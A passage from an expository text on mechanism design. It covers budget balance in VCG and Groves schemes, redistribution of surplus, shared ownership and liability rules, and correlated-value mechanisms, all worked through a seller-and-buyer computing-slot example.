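Each term in the expanded square involves the θs of only one or two agents. With three agents, every term therefore omits at least one agent's θ, so V splits as required. This fails with two agents because the product θ₁θ₂ involves both. Laffont and Maskin credit the balanced scheme for the quadratic case to Groves and Martin Loeb. They list several other simple families of valuations for which balance fails and conjecture that the quadratic family is the only nontrivial exception.

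For most problems, imbalance is also the normal case. *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (Walker, 1980) shows that, for a broad class of problems, any scheme immune to lying reaches non-optimal outcomes for virtually all preferences. An outcome counts as non-optimal here if the group loses money to an outsider, even when it makes the right decision. *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) extends the result to ordinary exchange economies. If the participants cannot be divided into groups with no possible conflict between them, every continuous scheme that makes honesty a dominant strategy fails to reach an optimal outcome on an open and dense set of preferences. Failures therefore occur arbitrarily close to any combination of preferences, and each failure survives small changes.

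These results do not measure the size of the loss, and an open and dense set can still have a low probability. The slot is also outside Hurwicz and Walker's theorem, because its owner changes abruptly. For example, at a fixed price of 1/2, the outcome is optimal when s is 0.3 and b is 0.7, and it stays optimal if either value changes slightly.

### When money is left over and when it is missing

Suppose a project is worth +5, −3 and −1 to three agents. The total is +1, so they should go ahead. Without the first agent, the others would reject the project and avoid a combined loss of 4, so the VCG mechanism charges the first agent 4. The other two pay nothing, because removing either of them would not change the decision. The project creates a gain of 1 but the mechanism collects 4, so if that money leaves the group, the agents are together worse off by 3 than if they had never considered the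 project.

Using the charge of 4 to compensate the losers would give them a reason to exaggerate, even though 4 is exactly what they lose. The agent who loses 3 could claim to lose 3.9. The project would still go ahead, the charge would rise to 4.9, and the agent would collect an extra 0.9.

In trade, VCG payments run a deficit instead. The first agent in the project pays because its presence harms the others, but S and B help each other, since neither can gain from a deal without the other. Each therefore adds the whole gain of b − s to the total, and a VCG mechanism must leave each of them with that much. Their gains sum to 2(b − s), but the trade produces only b − s, so the deficit is b − s.

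Whether the scheme runs a surplus or a deficit depends on who owns the slot. If nobody owns it and the winner pays the lower value, there is a surplus. In the uniform case, the winner's value averages 2/3 and its payment 1/3, so the agents together keep only 1/3, half of what the slot is worth to the winner. Tossing a coin, with no payments, would give them 1/2 on average. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* makes the general point that agents may end up with more if the scheme can sometimes choose an inefficient outcome.

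S and B can also lie together at the expense of an outsider who agrees to cover the deficit in trade. If S reports 0 and B reports 1, the broker pays S 1 and collects nothing from B, whatever the slot is worth. Laffont and Maskin show for public goods that, under mild conditions, no efficient dominant-strategy scheme can prevent even one pair of agents from lying together if they can pay each other. Schemes with a surplus have the same weakness. In an example from Levin, one bidder values two items together at 10, and two others want one item each, which they value at 2. If those two both report 9, they win and pay 1 each, and the total value falls from 10 to 4.

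### A second proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

So far, honesty has had to be optimal whatever the others report. If it only has to be optimal on average, Groves schemes still determine how much money an efficient scheme can raise. Krishna and Perry show that the choice of outcomes fixes each agent's expected gain up to a constant, even with many agents and outcomes. The rent formulas established this for S and B. Every efficient scheme therefore gives each agent the same expected gain as a Groves scheme, plus or minus a fixed amount.

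To raise as much money as possible, the designer increases each agent's fixed charge until some type of that agent is only just willing to take part. Krishna and Perry call this the "most reluctant" type and the resulting scheme a generalised VCG mechanism. On average, it raises at least as much as any other efficient scheme that every type would join. Honesty is still a dominant strategy in this mechanism, so requiring only Bayesian honesty raises no extra money.

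If the generalised VCG mechanism runs an expected deficit, every efficient and voluntary scheme does. If it does not, Krishna and Perry construct a balanced one:

1. Start with the efficient, balanced scheme that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, and independently Arrow, discovered.
2. Add a fixed amount to, or subtract one from, the payments of every agent except the first, so that each expects exactly what it would get from the generalised VCG mechanism. Fixed amounts do not affect honesty.
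3. Give the first agent whatever is left over, or charge it for any shortage. It then expects at least as much as under the generalised VCG mechanism, because that mechanism did not need outside money on average.

An efficient, voluntary and balanced scheme with Bayesian honesty therefore exists if and only if the generalised VCG mechanism runs no expected deficit.

For the slot, the most reluctant seller has value 1 and the most reluctant buyer has value 0. Neither ever trades, so the generalised VCG mechanism charges them nothing and is the same as the broker's scheme. Its expected deficit is positive, so no efficient, voluntary and balanced scheme exists. This proof replaces the three integrals with one calculation of the payments.

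The case where S's value is never above 0.4 and B's is never below 0.6 also passes the test. Those two values are then the most reluctant types, so the generalised VCG mechanism charges B 0.6, pays S 0.4 and has a surplus. A slot without an owner passes too, since the winner pays min(s, b) and nobody receives anything. Trade is so expensive because an owner who refuses keeps the slot.

Krishna and Perry assume that the possible values have no gaps, and they show why this matters with a two-bidder auction. The first bidder's value is uniform from 0 to 3, and the second's is uniform over the same range except for a gap between 1 and 2. The seller can run a second-price auction and also charge the second bidder 1/6 if it reports a value of 2 or more, whether or not it wins. A bidder with value 2 could avoid the fee by reporting 1, but it would then win less often, and its expected loss would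 equal the fee. The seller can therefore collect more than the VCG payments, which would be impossible without the gap.

### Returning the surplus

A scheme that collects too much can return the surplus and keep agents honest only if each agent's refund does not depend on its own report. *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Guo, 2009) illustrates this with three agents who value an item at 2, 4 and 3. The winner pays 3, and equal shares would return 1 to each agent. But the agent with value 3 sets the price, so it could report 3.9 and raise its refund to 1.3.

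The mechanism in Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006) meets this condition by giving each of n agents 1/n of the second-highest report among the other agents. Suppose four agents report 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8. The two highest bidders each get back 5/4 and the other two each get 8/4, so the mechanism returns 6.5, or 81% of the payment. The amount left over is always 2/n times the difference between the second-highest and third-highest reports. In the uniform case, it averages 2/(n(n + 1)), which is 1/6 for three agents and less than 0.02 for ten.

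Cavallo's claim that no anonymous scheme with the same properties ever returns more is too strong. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, look for the scheme that guarantees the largest share of the payments is returned in the worst case. For one item and four agents, their scheme gives each agent 2/7 of the second-highest report among the others, minus 1/7 of the third-highest. Neither rule always returns more. If the reports are 10, 8, 0 and 0, their scheme returns about 4.6, compared with 4 under Cavallo's rule. If the reports are 10, 8, 5 and 4, it returns only 5, compared with 6.5.

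For one item and n agents, the share that Guo and Conitzer can guarantee is

1 − (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1).

Guo and Conitzer's scheme guarantees to return at least 1/3 of the payments with three agents, 4/7 with four and over 98% with ten. Cavallo's rule guarantees 1 − 2/n, which is 80% for ten agents. Guo and Conitzer's scheme leaves very little money over in a large group, but the group must still dispose of it. One of Cavallo's conditions for running his scheme without a central authority is that the agents can publicly destroy money.

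Refunds do not help S and B. When S owns the slot, the scheme runs a deficit, so there is no surplus to return. When nobody owns it, there is a surplus, but with only two agents, each refund could depend only on the other agent's report. Even if that report is high, the winner pays nothing when the recipient reports zero, so a refund would require outside money. Because the refund cannot depend on the recipient's own report, the scheme cannot pay one when the recipient reports a higher value either.

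The same reasoning rules out refunds in larger groups if agents might have any valuation. In the project with net values of +5, −3 and −1, the agent who loses 3 could have reported a gain of 100. Removing any one agent would then leave the decision unchanged, so nobody would pay. The refund to the agent who loses 3 must therefore be zero, and similar false reports show that the other two refunds must be zero too. Cavallo proves that this holds generally for unrestricted valuations. Refunds are possible in an auction because we know each bidder cares only about whether it gets the item.

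### Ignoring one agent

A group can balance its budget exactly if it leaves one agent out of the decision. The others run a VCG mechanism among themselves and give their payments to the agent they left out, who cannot influence the outcome or the amount. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) calls this agent a *sink*.

Suppose the sink in our project is the agent who loses 3. The other two have net values of +5 and −1, so they go ahead, and the first agent pays 1 to the sink. The group keeps its full gain of 1. If the sink is the agent who loses 1, the group also keeps its full gain, and the sink receives 3. If the sink is the agent who gains 5, the others reject the project and the group loses the gain of 1. Choosing the sink at random therefore leaves the group with 2/3 on average, whereas the ordinary VCG mechanism leaves it with −3.

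The table shows the agents' average total utility under each scheme for a slot that nobody owns, when the agents' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The totals exclude money that leaves the group.

| Agents | Highest total value | VCG without refunds | Cavallo's refunds | One agent ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
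| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Ignoring one agent reduces the total value by 1/(n(n + 1)) on average, exactly half of what Cavallo's scheme leaves over. The ignored agent rarely has the highest value and no money is wasted, so this crude method does better than Cavallo's scheme even though Cavallo's is efficient.

Nath and Sandholm prove that a broad class of balanced schemes must have a sink, an agent whose reported values get no weight in the choice of outcome. They assume that each agent's value for each outcome can lie anywhere in the same bounded open interval. Their result covers deterministic schemes that make honesty a dominant strategy and are *neutral*, meaning that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing else. Such a scheme has to choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of reported values, and its payments can balance only if at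 least one agent's weight is zero.

In the worst case, the total loss is as large as the range of one agent's possible values, however many agents there are, so the loss per agent falls in proportion to 1/n. Choosing the sink at random roughly halves the worst-case expected loss when there are only two outcomes, but doesn't improve it when there are more outcomes than agents. Nath and Sandholm tested random sinks on real ratings of films and jokes, with groups of 10 to 210 people. Average losses were between 5 and almost 100 times smaller than the worst-case figure, with the biggest difference in the largest groups.

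Ignoring one agent works poorly for S and B. If the scheme ignores B, S always keeps the slot. If it ignores S, B gets the slot for nothing, and S would refuse to take part. The fixed price of 1/2 avoids this because it is not neutral. S keeps the slot unless both agents accept the price. The payments balance and the scheme responds to both agents' values, but it leaves the slot with the agent who values it less in a quarter of all cases.

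## When agents may refuse, and what they hold if they do

A scheme that makes honesty a dominant strategy must lose money, have money left over, or sometimes choose the wrong outcome. If honesty only has to be optimal on average, S and B can have an efficient outcome and payments that sum to zero, as long as neither can refuse to take part once it knows its own value.

### Paying for the expected effect on others

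A Groves scheme pays each agent the value that the others report for the chosen outcome. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), replaced this amount with its expectation. Agent i receives

E[the others' total value for the efficient outcome, given i's report],

where E averages over the others' possible values. On average, i still bears the full effect of its report on everyone else, so honesty is its best policy if it expects the others to be honest. But the payment now depends on i's report alone, so the other agents can fund it in equal shares. No agent's own report affects what it contributes to the others' payments, so the contributions do not give anyone a reason to lie. All the money comes from within the group, and the budget always balances.

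Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, extended Kenneth Arrow's version of this idea to problems with several stages and called it the expected-externality principle. They describe it as an extension of the familiar pollution rule of paying each agent the total benefit that its action brings to everyone else.

For the slot, we can work out the effect of each report separately. If S reports s, B gets the slot whenever b exceeds s, and this is worth ∫ b db from s to 1, or (1 − s²)/2, to B on average. B pays S this amount. If B reports b, it takes the slot from every seller whose value is below b, which costs S ∫ s ds from 0 to b, or b²/2, on average. B pays S this amount too. B would then lose on average, so S returns a fixed 1/4, which does not affect anyone's honesty. In total, B pays

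(1 − s²)/2 + b²/2 − 1/4,

whether or not the slot changes hands. With our usual values of 0.3 and 0.7, B gets the slot and pays 0.45. If S's value is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, S keeps the slot and B still pays 0.05.

Suppose B's value is b and it reports b′. It gets the slot with probability b′, and its expected gain is b·b′ − b′²/2 − 1/12, which is highest when b′ = b. Honesty is therefore optimal for B, but only on average, as with the mediator in the sealed-offer sale.

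The payments also depend on the distribution of values. Suppose B believes that s is uniform between 0 and 1/2, but the scheme charges B as if s were uniform between 0 and 1. If B's value were 0.4, B would report 0.5 and could take the slot from a seller who values it more. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assume that each agent's beliefs about the others are common knowledge and do not vary with its own value. They call this condition very restrictive, and show that a weaker one is enough when each agent has finitely many possible values.

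### Who pays for the missing sixth

An honest buyer expects to gain b²/2 − 1/12, and an honest seller expects to gain (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12. Each of these averages 1/12 over all possible values, so S and B share the first-best gain of 1/6 equally. But a buyer with value 0 expects to lose 1/12, and so does a seller with value 1. These losses add up to 1/6, the minimum subsidy from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The money an outsider would have had to supply now comes from the agents with the least to gain from trade. If agents had the choice, buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with values above about 0.59 would refuse.

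A different fixed amount only moves the loss from one side to the other. When presenting an early version of his paper at Stanford, Zeckhauser offered to sell Arrow a necktie under this kind of scheme. The audience helped estimate the distribution of what Arrow might pay. Zeckhauser would name a price, and Arrow would pay him the expected gain to a buyer at that price, whether or not he bought the tie, plus the price if he did. The seller then does best to name his true value. If both values had been uniform between 0 and 1 and the tie had been worth nothing to Arrow, he would have expected to pay 1/6 without getting the tie. The seller never loses under this version, and the buyer bears the whole shortfall.

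Pratt and Zeckhauser mention adding a constant to the payments, perhaps to make both parties want to participate. This works for agents who do not yet know their values, but for the slot, no constant can make every type willing to join.

### Signing before the values are known

If S and B sign the contract ex ante, before either knows its value, each expects to gain 1/12 and neither has a reason to refuse. The slot will then always go to the agent that values it more. Some types would refuse the same payments at the interim stage, when each agent knows only its own value.

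Signing early avoids the theorem, but only if the agents sign before they know much about their values. Suppose B has learned only that its value is below 1/2. It then expects to lose 1/24 from the contract, and so does a seller who has learned only that its value is above 1/2. Changing the fixed amount cannot satisfy both. An agent's willingness to sign may also reveal information about its value. If buyers who expect low values don't sign, the remaining buyers have higher values on average than the contract assumes, and its payments no longer match the expected effects.

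The contract must also bind the agents after each learns its own value. A penalty of 1/12 for leaving would then keep every type in, since no type expects to lose more than that. But the loss can be much larger once both values are known. If s is 0.9 and b is 1, S must hand over the slot for 0.345, although it is worth 0.9 to S. A court or some other enforcer has to make S comply, and S has to be able to bear the loss. If S could walk away at the last moment, the contract would have to pass the ex post test, which is stricter than the one in the theorem.

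Early signing also requires the agents to know of each other and what they will trade. The owner of a computing slot may first hear of B when B's job is already waiting, and by then B knows what the slot is worth to it. To sign in advance with every possible buyer, the owner would need a contract that covers all of them and every slot they might want. I think this lack of early knowledge is the most common obstacle, because it arises even where courts work well. Repeated dealings can sometimes replace an early contract, and AI agents might be able to commit earlier than people, but neither helps two strangers who meet once, when each already knows its own value.

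### Sharing the slot

Agents who already know their values can still agree on a scheme before they know which of them will own the good. In the 1980s, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to allocate cellular-telephone licences by lottery after closing the list of applicants. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, pointed out that before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owned 1/n of the licence. They suggested that the applicants form a cartel, which would be certain to win, and then use a bidding game to decide which of them got the licence. If the applicants waited until after the draw, one of them would own the whole licence, and no voluntary resale scheme could always be efficient.

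To see why shared ownership helps, suppose S owns a share r of the slot and B owns 1 − r. We assume a share r is worth r times the value of the whole slot, so if they make no deal, S gets rs and B gets (1 − r)b. The efficient outcome is still to give the whole slot to whoever values it more.

1. Let U(v) be the expected utility of an agent with value v under an efficient scheme, including the value of the slot if it gets it. In the uniform case, the agent gets the slot with probability v. As in the proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, honesty makes U rise at this rate, so U(v) = U(0) + v²/2.
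2. S's gain from taking part is U(s) − rs, or U(0) + s²/2 − rs. This is lowest at s = r, where it equals U(0) − r²/2. S is therefore always willing to take part if its U(0) is at least r²/2. Likewise, B's U(0) must be at least (1 − r)²/2.
3. The slot is worth 2/3 on average to the agent who values it more. The v²/2 terms average 1/6 for each agent, which leaves 1/3 for the two U(0)s together.
4. Efficient trade is therefore possible if r²/2 + (1 − r)²/2 is at most 1/3, which simplifies to

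r(1 − r) ≥ 1/6.

The condition holds if neither agent owns more than about 79% of the slot. The minimum subsidy is 1/6 − r(1 − r), where r is S's share. If S owns everything, the subsidy is the familiar 1/6. If each agent owns half, it is −1/12, so the scheme could pay an outsider 1/12 on average and still be acceptable to both agents.

Equal ownership also moves the most reluctant type from one end of the range to the middle. A half-owner gains least when its value is 1/2, because it is then equally likely to buy the other half or sell its own. A seller wants to overstate its value and a buyer wants to understate it, but this agent does not know which it will be, so it has no reason to do either. Cramton and colleagues explain that it therefore needs no compensation for telling the truth.

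They prove that equal shares allow efficient trade for any number of partners, whatever distribution the values come from, provided that it is the same for everyone and has no gaps. A single owner never does, even with many potential buyers. With n partners and uniform values, the condition becomes

r₁^(n/(n−1)) + … + rₙ^(n/(n−1)) ≤ n/(n + 1).

About 58% of all possible divisions between two partners satisfy it, compared with 93% for four partners and 99% for six.

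Their bidding game closely resembles the contract S and B could have signed in advance. With two partners, each submits a bid, and the higher bidder wins the slot and pays the other the difference between the bids. A partner with value v bids v²/2, so the payment from B to S is (b² − s²)/2, which is negative when S wins. Before the bidding, the smaller owner also pays the larger one a fixed amount, which is (2r − 1)/4 if S has the larger share r. If S is the sole owner, this amount is 1/4, and the payments are exactly those of the expected-externality contract above. Some types reject those payments when S owns the whole slot, but every type accepts them, with a smaller fixed amount, once ownership is sufficiently mixed.

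Equal partners can use an even simpler procedure. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder gets the slot and pays the other agent half the average of the two bids. In the uniform case, each bids 2v/3 + 1/6. With values of 0.3 and 0.7, the bids are about 0.37 and 0.63, so the second agent pays 0.25 for the other's half and each gains 0.1. This bidding formula is halfway between the formulas for S's ask and B's offer when S was the sole owner. Because both half-owners use the same formula, the agent with the higher value always bids more, and shading no longer prevents efficient trade. This procedure works without a prior payment if neither share exceeds about 58%.

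Many real partnerships use a different rule, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. This rule is not efficient even with equal shares. In the uniform case, a partner with value 0.7 does best to name a price of 0.6 for the whole slot. If the other partner's value is 0.65, the other partner buys, although the first values the slot more.

Owners cannot always divide a good in this way. Half a computing slot may be too short to finish a job, and half a licence may be useless. A random draw for the whole good can replace physical shares, but the agents must then make their deal before the draw.

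### When the status quo rules out efficiency

*Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2016) gives general conditions under which the status quo makes efficient bargaining impossible. The first is that each agent has an *adverse efficient-opt-out type*. This is a possible value at which the agent's refusal to take part does not prevent the efficient outcome, whatever the others' values are, and leaves the others as badly off, on average, as its refusal at any other value would.

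For a sole owner, value 1 is such a type, because the owner should keep the slot anyway. For a buyer, value 0 is such a type, because the buyer should never get the slot. The requirement about the others holds automatically here, since B's position after S refuses does not depend on s, and S's position after B refuses does not depend on b. A half-owner has no such type, because its refusal leaves the slot divided, which is inefficient unless the two values are equal.

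The second condition is that, for every combination of values, the agents can divide the total value so that no agent gets more than it adds to the total, compared with what the others would have if it refused. These divisions form the *marginal core*, and with positive probability there must be more than one. If s is 0.3 and b is 0.7, each agent adds 0.4, and any price from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a division in the marginal core.

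The two conditions together imply a deficit. Under the first, an efficient scheme that everyone will join must give each agent, on average, at least what it adds to the total. Under the second, these amounts add up to at least the gain available, and sometimes more, as when the VCG mechanism had to leave S and B the whole gain each. This argument requires no integrals, and it covers property rights more complicated than ownership. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A 90% share fails the first condition, but r(1 − r) is still too small for efficient trade.

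The deficit also depends on who owns the good. Segal and Whinston show that if both agents' values range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, the subsidy is smallest when the agent with the higher average value is the owner. A pollution example from Pratt and Zeckhauser shows the same effect, although the ranges there differ. An upstream firm can treat its waste at a cost uniform between 0 and 1. Treatment saves a downstream firm an amount uniform between 1/2 and 1. If the upstream firm may pollute freely, the minimum subsidy is 1/6. If it must treat the waste unless the downstream firm agrees otherwise, the minimum subsidy is only 1/24, because treatment is then the status quo and is usually the efficient outcome.

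With more agents, the best owner may change once bargaining is possible. Segal and Whinston consider two spectrum licences that could go to one national firm or to two regional firms. If the firms couldn't trade, the national firm should get both licences whenever its average value for the pair exceeds the sum of the regional firms' average values. But if they can trade, and one licence is worth almost as much to the national firm as two, giving the licences to the regional firms always leads to a smaller subsidy. The subsidy depends on how much each firm could hold back by refusing.

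### The right to take and pay

The status quo can also give one agent an option. Under a *liability rule*, B may take the slot without S's consent by paying a fixed price p. Courts apply a similar rule when they let a factory pollute but make it pay damages. S and B can still bargain for a better outcome, but if they fail to agree, B takes the slot whenever b exceeds p.

Efficient bargaining remains impossible without a subsidy. S has an adverse efficient-opt-out type at s = p, because B then takes the slot exactly when it should. B has one at 0 if p is above S's average value, and at 1 if p is below it. Segal and Whinston show that the subsidy needed is lowest when p equals S's average value, which is 1/2 in the uniform case. At that price, the slot goes to the right agent three times out of four even without bargaining, and the average loss is 1/24. The minimum subsidy is also 1/24, a quarter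 of what it would be if S simply owned the slot.

Without an outside subsidy, 1/2 is still the best price in the uniform case. S and B can use a smaller version of the second-best scheme when both values are below 1/2 or both are above it. In the other cases, B's decision is right without any bargaining. The table compares several status quos, assuming S and B use the best scheme available under each one.

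| If there is no deal | Average subsidy for efficient trade | Average loss without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| S keeps the slot | 0.167 | 0.026 |
| B may take it for 0.84 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| B may take it for 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Each owns half | none | none |

In the second row, a high price gives B a small additional right but makes the outcome worse. For uniform values, the loss is greater than under simple ownership whenever p lies between about 0.72 and 1, and Segal and Whinston prove that prices close enough to either end of the price range are harmful for other distributions too. If p is just below 1, B rarely uses its option, so the outcome without a deal hardly improves. But S expects to profit when B does take the slot, and B expects to profit from having the option, so both demand more before they agree to anything else. Moving slightly from sole ownership towards a more balanced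 arrangement can thus make bargaining less efficient, which one would not expect from the results on shared ownership.

Segal and Whinston show that, once bargaining is possible, a fixed price that both agents must accept is never a better fallback than simple ownership and can be worse. The agents least willing to take part are still the seller with value 1 and the buyer with value 0, who would not trade at the fixed price, so the minimum subsidy stays at 1/6. Some other agents would trade at that price, and they are harder to satisfy because they have more to lose by giving it up.

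### The owner's advantage

When values are private, the outcome depends on who holds the right, whereas Coase's cattle-raiser keeps the same number of steers whether or not the law makes him liable. Under the second-best rule for the slot, B ends up with it in 9/32 of cases (about 28%) if S is the initial owner and in 23/32 (about 72%) if B is. An efficient rule would give B the slot in 50% of cases.

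*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) shows that the same bias appears even when the agents can choose any amount, rather than having to trade all of an indivisible slot or none of it. In the paper's main example, a polluter and a victim choose a level of pollution x between 0 and 1. It is worth b(2x − x²) to the polluter and costs the victim cx², where b and c are private and uniform between 0 and 1. The efficient level is b/(b + c), which averages 1/2.

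The status quo is x = 0 if the victim holds the right and x = 1 if the polluter does. McKelvey and Page prove that in every equilibrium of every voluntary bargaining game without outside money, average pollution is below 1/2 when the status quo is 0 and above 1/2 when it is 1. For a broader class of preferences, still with uniform b and c, they show that the most efficient equilibrium never moves too far from the status quo and sometimes does not move far enough.

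We can also use their conditions to calculate the size of the bias in the main example. When the victim holds the right, the best scheme sets pollution as if the polluter's b were lower by about 0.135. If b and c are both 0.5, pollution is about 0.42 instead of 0.5. Average pollution is about 0.41 when the victim holds the right and, by symmetry, about 0.59 when the polluter does. Coase expected the assignment of the right to affect only who pays whom, but giving it to the polluter instead of the victim raises average pollution by more than 40%, even with the best possible bargaining procedure.

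## Correlated values, other preferences and repeated deals

So far, S and B have been risk-neutral agents with independent, purely private values who make one deal over one indivisible slot. Relaxing most of these assumptions can make efficient trade possible, usually with some drawback, but relaxing the assumption that values are private makes it harder.

### Bets on the other agent's report

Two agents that use the same kind of computing capacity probably both value it more when demand is high. S can then infer something about B's value from its own, and a scheme can use this correlation to punish lies.

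In Myerson's example, the object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. When all four combinations were equally likely, efficient trade created $35 on average but required rents of at least $40. Now suppose the values are correlated, so each agent thinks there is a 55% chance that the two values are both high or both low, whichever its own value is. Efficient trade then creates $33.50 on average. If money changes hands only when the object does, the rents come to $36, which is still more than trade creates.

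A broker can eliminate the rents by adding a bet:

1. A seller who reports $80 receives $80 if the object is sold and must also bet on the buyer's report. The seller wins $162 if the buyer reports $100 and loses $198 if the buyer reports $20.
2. For a true $80 seller, the bet is fair, since 0.55 × 162 − 0.45 × 198 = 0.
3. A $0 seller thinks the buyer will report $100 only 45% of the time. By claiming $80, it would gain 0.45 × 80 = $36 from the sale but lose 0.55 × 198 − 0.45 × 162 = $36 on the bet. Lying therefore gains it nothing, even if an honest $0 seller receives nothing for the object.
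4. A buyer who reports $20 must accept the mirror image of this bet.

The object always goes to the agent who values it more, and neither agent keeps any rent. The broker collects the whole $33.50 on average and can return it in fixed sums that make both agents willing to join.

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that a seller facing informed bidders can construct such lotteries when no type of a bidder has beliefs about the other bidders that are a weighted average of the beliefs of that bidder's other types. If a bidder has two types, their beliefs need only differ. Reny and McAfee (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mecanism Design*, gave a condition under which a scheme can make rents arbitrarily small for a large class of problems. They also found an efficient solution for bargaining between two agents,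 under further conditions on how the agents' values are related.

Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, write out the bargaining solution. In their model, each value is the sum of a common level that nobody knows anything about beforehand and an independent standard normal term. With one seller (S) and one buyer (B), their formulas imply that if there is a deal, S receives the value B reported and B pays that value minus 0.89. If there is no deal, B pays 0.89.

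B thinks a deal has a 50% chance whatever its own value is, so it expects to break even. Reporting a lower value would reduce the price but make B more likely to lose the 0.89, and these effects cancel out at the honest report. S receives the whole gain from trade, which averages 0.56.

### Keeping the money among the agents

Both schemes balance only on average. In the two-type example, before any fixed sums, the broker loses $142 when both values are high or both are low, and collects $396 when the seller reports $80 and the buyer reports $20.

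The seller and buyer cannot bet against each other instead, because each would gain by making the other appear to have lied. In this example, no scheme with direct payments between them is efficient and voluntary and leads both to report honestly unless the chance of matching values is at least 60%. At 60%, the rents equal the gains from trade, so bets are unnecessary.

A third agent, C, can help keep S and B honest. Suppose C is equally likely to report a high or a low value when S and B have both reported honestly. If S has lied, C reports a high value only 40% of the time, and if B has lied, 60% of the time. Let S and B bet $1 on C's report, with S winning if it is high and B winning if it is low. The bet is fair if both were honest. If either has lied, that agent expects to lose 20 cents to the other. The scheme can raise the stakes until neither gains by lying, but it needs further bets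 to keep C honest.

*Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2008) shows exactly when this works for any number of agents with finitely many types. It requires Crémer and McLean's condition, which ensures that every lie changes the pattern of reports, and a second condition called *identifiability*. Identifiability means that whenever the pattern of reports differs from the expected one, there is at least one agent and one reported type for which a lie by that agent alone could not explain the pattern. The scheme can then give that agent the money from the punishments without rewarding a liar.

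If both conditions hold, the agents can balance their payments exactly and carry out any decision rule that produces a non-negative total gain on average. They can also divide the gain however they like. If either condition fails, efficient and voluntary trade is impossible for some preferences.

With three or more agents, almost all probability distributions satisfy both Crémer and McLean's condition and the identifiability condition, as long as no agent has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. The one exception is three agents with two types each, where 87.5% of distributions are identifiable. With two agents, only independent distributions are identifiable, and these fail Crémer and McLean's condition. S and B therefore have no general solution of this kind, although particular values can still allow efficient trade.

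Even a slight correlation between values can make efficient trade possible where it was impossible with independent values. The 2004 version of Kosenok and Severinov's paper, *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, gives an example with two buyers and two sellers in which efficient trade is impossible for some independent distributions of values. It becomes possible if a small amount of probability is moved from the combination of values with the least to gain from trade to the one with the most, or the other way round.

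### What the bets require

The change is this abrupt because the stakes can be any size. If the chance of matching values in the two-type example is 51% instead of 55%, the $80 seller must stand to win about $960 or lose about $1,000 on an object worth no more than $100. At 50.1%, the seller could lose $10,000. The stakes grow without limit as the values approach independence.

Agents therefore have to be indifferent to risk and able to cover very large losses. Obara (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction may fail if agents are risk-averse or have limited liability. Agents must also be unable to back out after they learn the result of the bet. *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms* (Severinov and Song, 2010) studies agents who can back out and gives a way to calculate the rents they keep.

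Even with moderate correlation, the losses are large compared with the gains from trade. In the model with normal values, B loses 0.89 half the time, while the average gain from trade is 0.56. With two buyers and two sellers, Satterthwaite and colleagues calculate that a buyer who doesn't trade loses 0.57. They also calculate that the scheme might need 1.87 in outside money, more than the total average gain of 1.33. A simple double auction needs no outside money, never leaves anyone with a loss, and achieves 92% of the gain.

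The designer must also know what each agent believes. Satterthwaite and colleagues cite Robert Wilson's criticism that such beliefs are not available as data for writing an institution's rules. If the broker thinks the chance of matching values is 55% when it is really 50%, a seller whose true value is $80 expects to lose $18 on the bet and refuses to take part.

Agents with different values may also have the same beliefs. Suppose some $0 sellers, like the $80 sellers, think the buyer has a 55% chance of reporting $100, perhaps because both groups have seen the same market forecast. Any bet that is fair for an $80 seller is also fair for these $0 sellers, so they can still imitate an $80 seller and must receive a rent. Kosenok and Severinov acknowledge that Neeman, and Heifetz and Neeman, showed that the usual claims about almost all distributions fail when beliefs and preferences can vary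 separately.

Obara adds that agents' own actions may affect the distribution of types, as in his example of two bidders who can pay to learn more about the object for sale. The seller may then be unable to take the whole surplus and may even have to use a simple mechanism. The bets are also vulnerable to collusion. In the two-type example, the seller and buyer could always report $80 and $100 and take $142 from the broker.

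Requiring dominant strategies would make beliefs irrelevant, but correlation would then become an obstacle. *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2024) proves that no dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the highest total value for every joint distribution. The theorem's reliance on independence is a mathematical weakness, but I doubt that it matters much in practice, because a scheme with modest stakes cannot gain much from weak correlation, and people would be reluctant to join one with large stakes.

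### When one agent knows what the slot is worth to the other

Values are *interdependent* when S knows something that matters to B, such as how often the slot's hardware fails. Suppose the slot is worth s to S and 1.5s to B, where s is uniform between 0 and 1 and only S knows it. B has no private information, and trade is always efficient. But at any price p up to 1, S accepts only if s is below p. The slot is then worth 0.75p to B on average, which is less than the price, so B refuses at every price.

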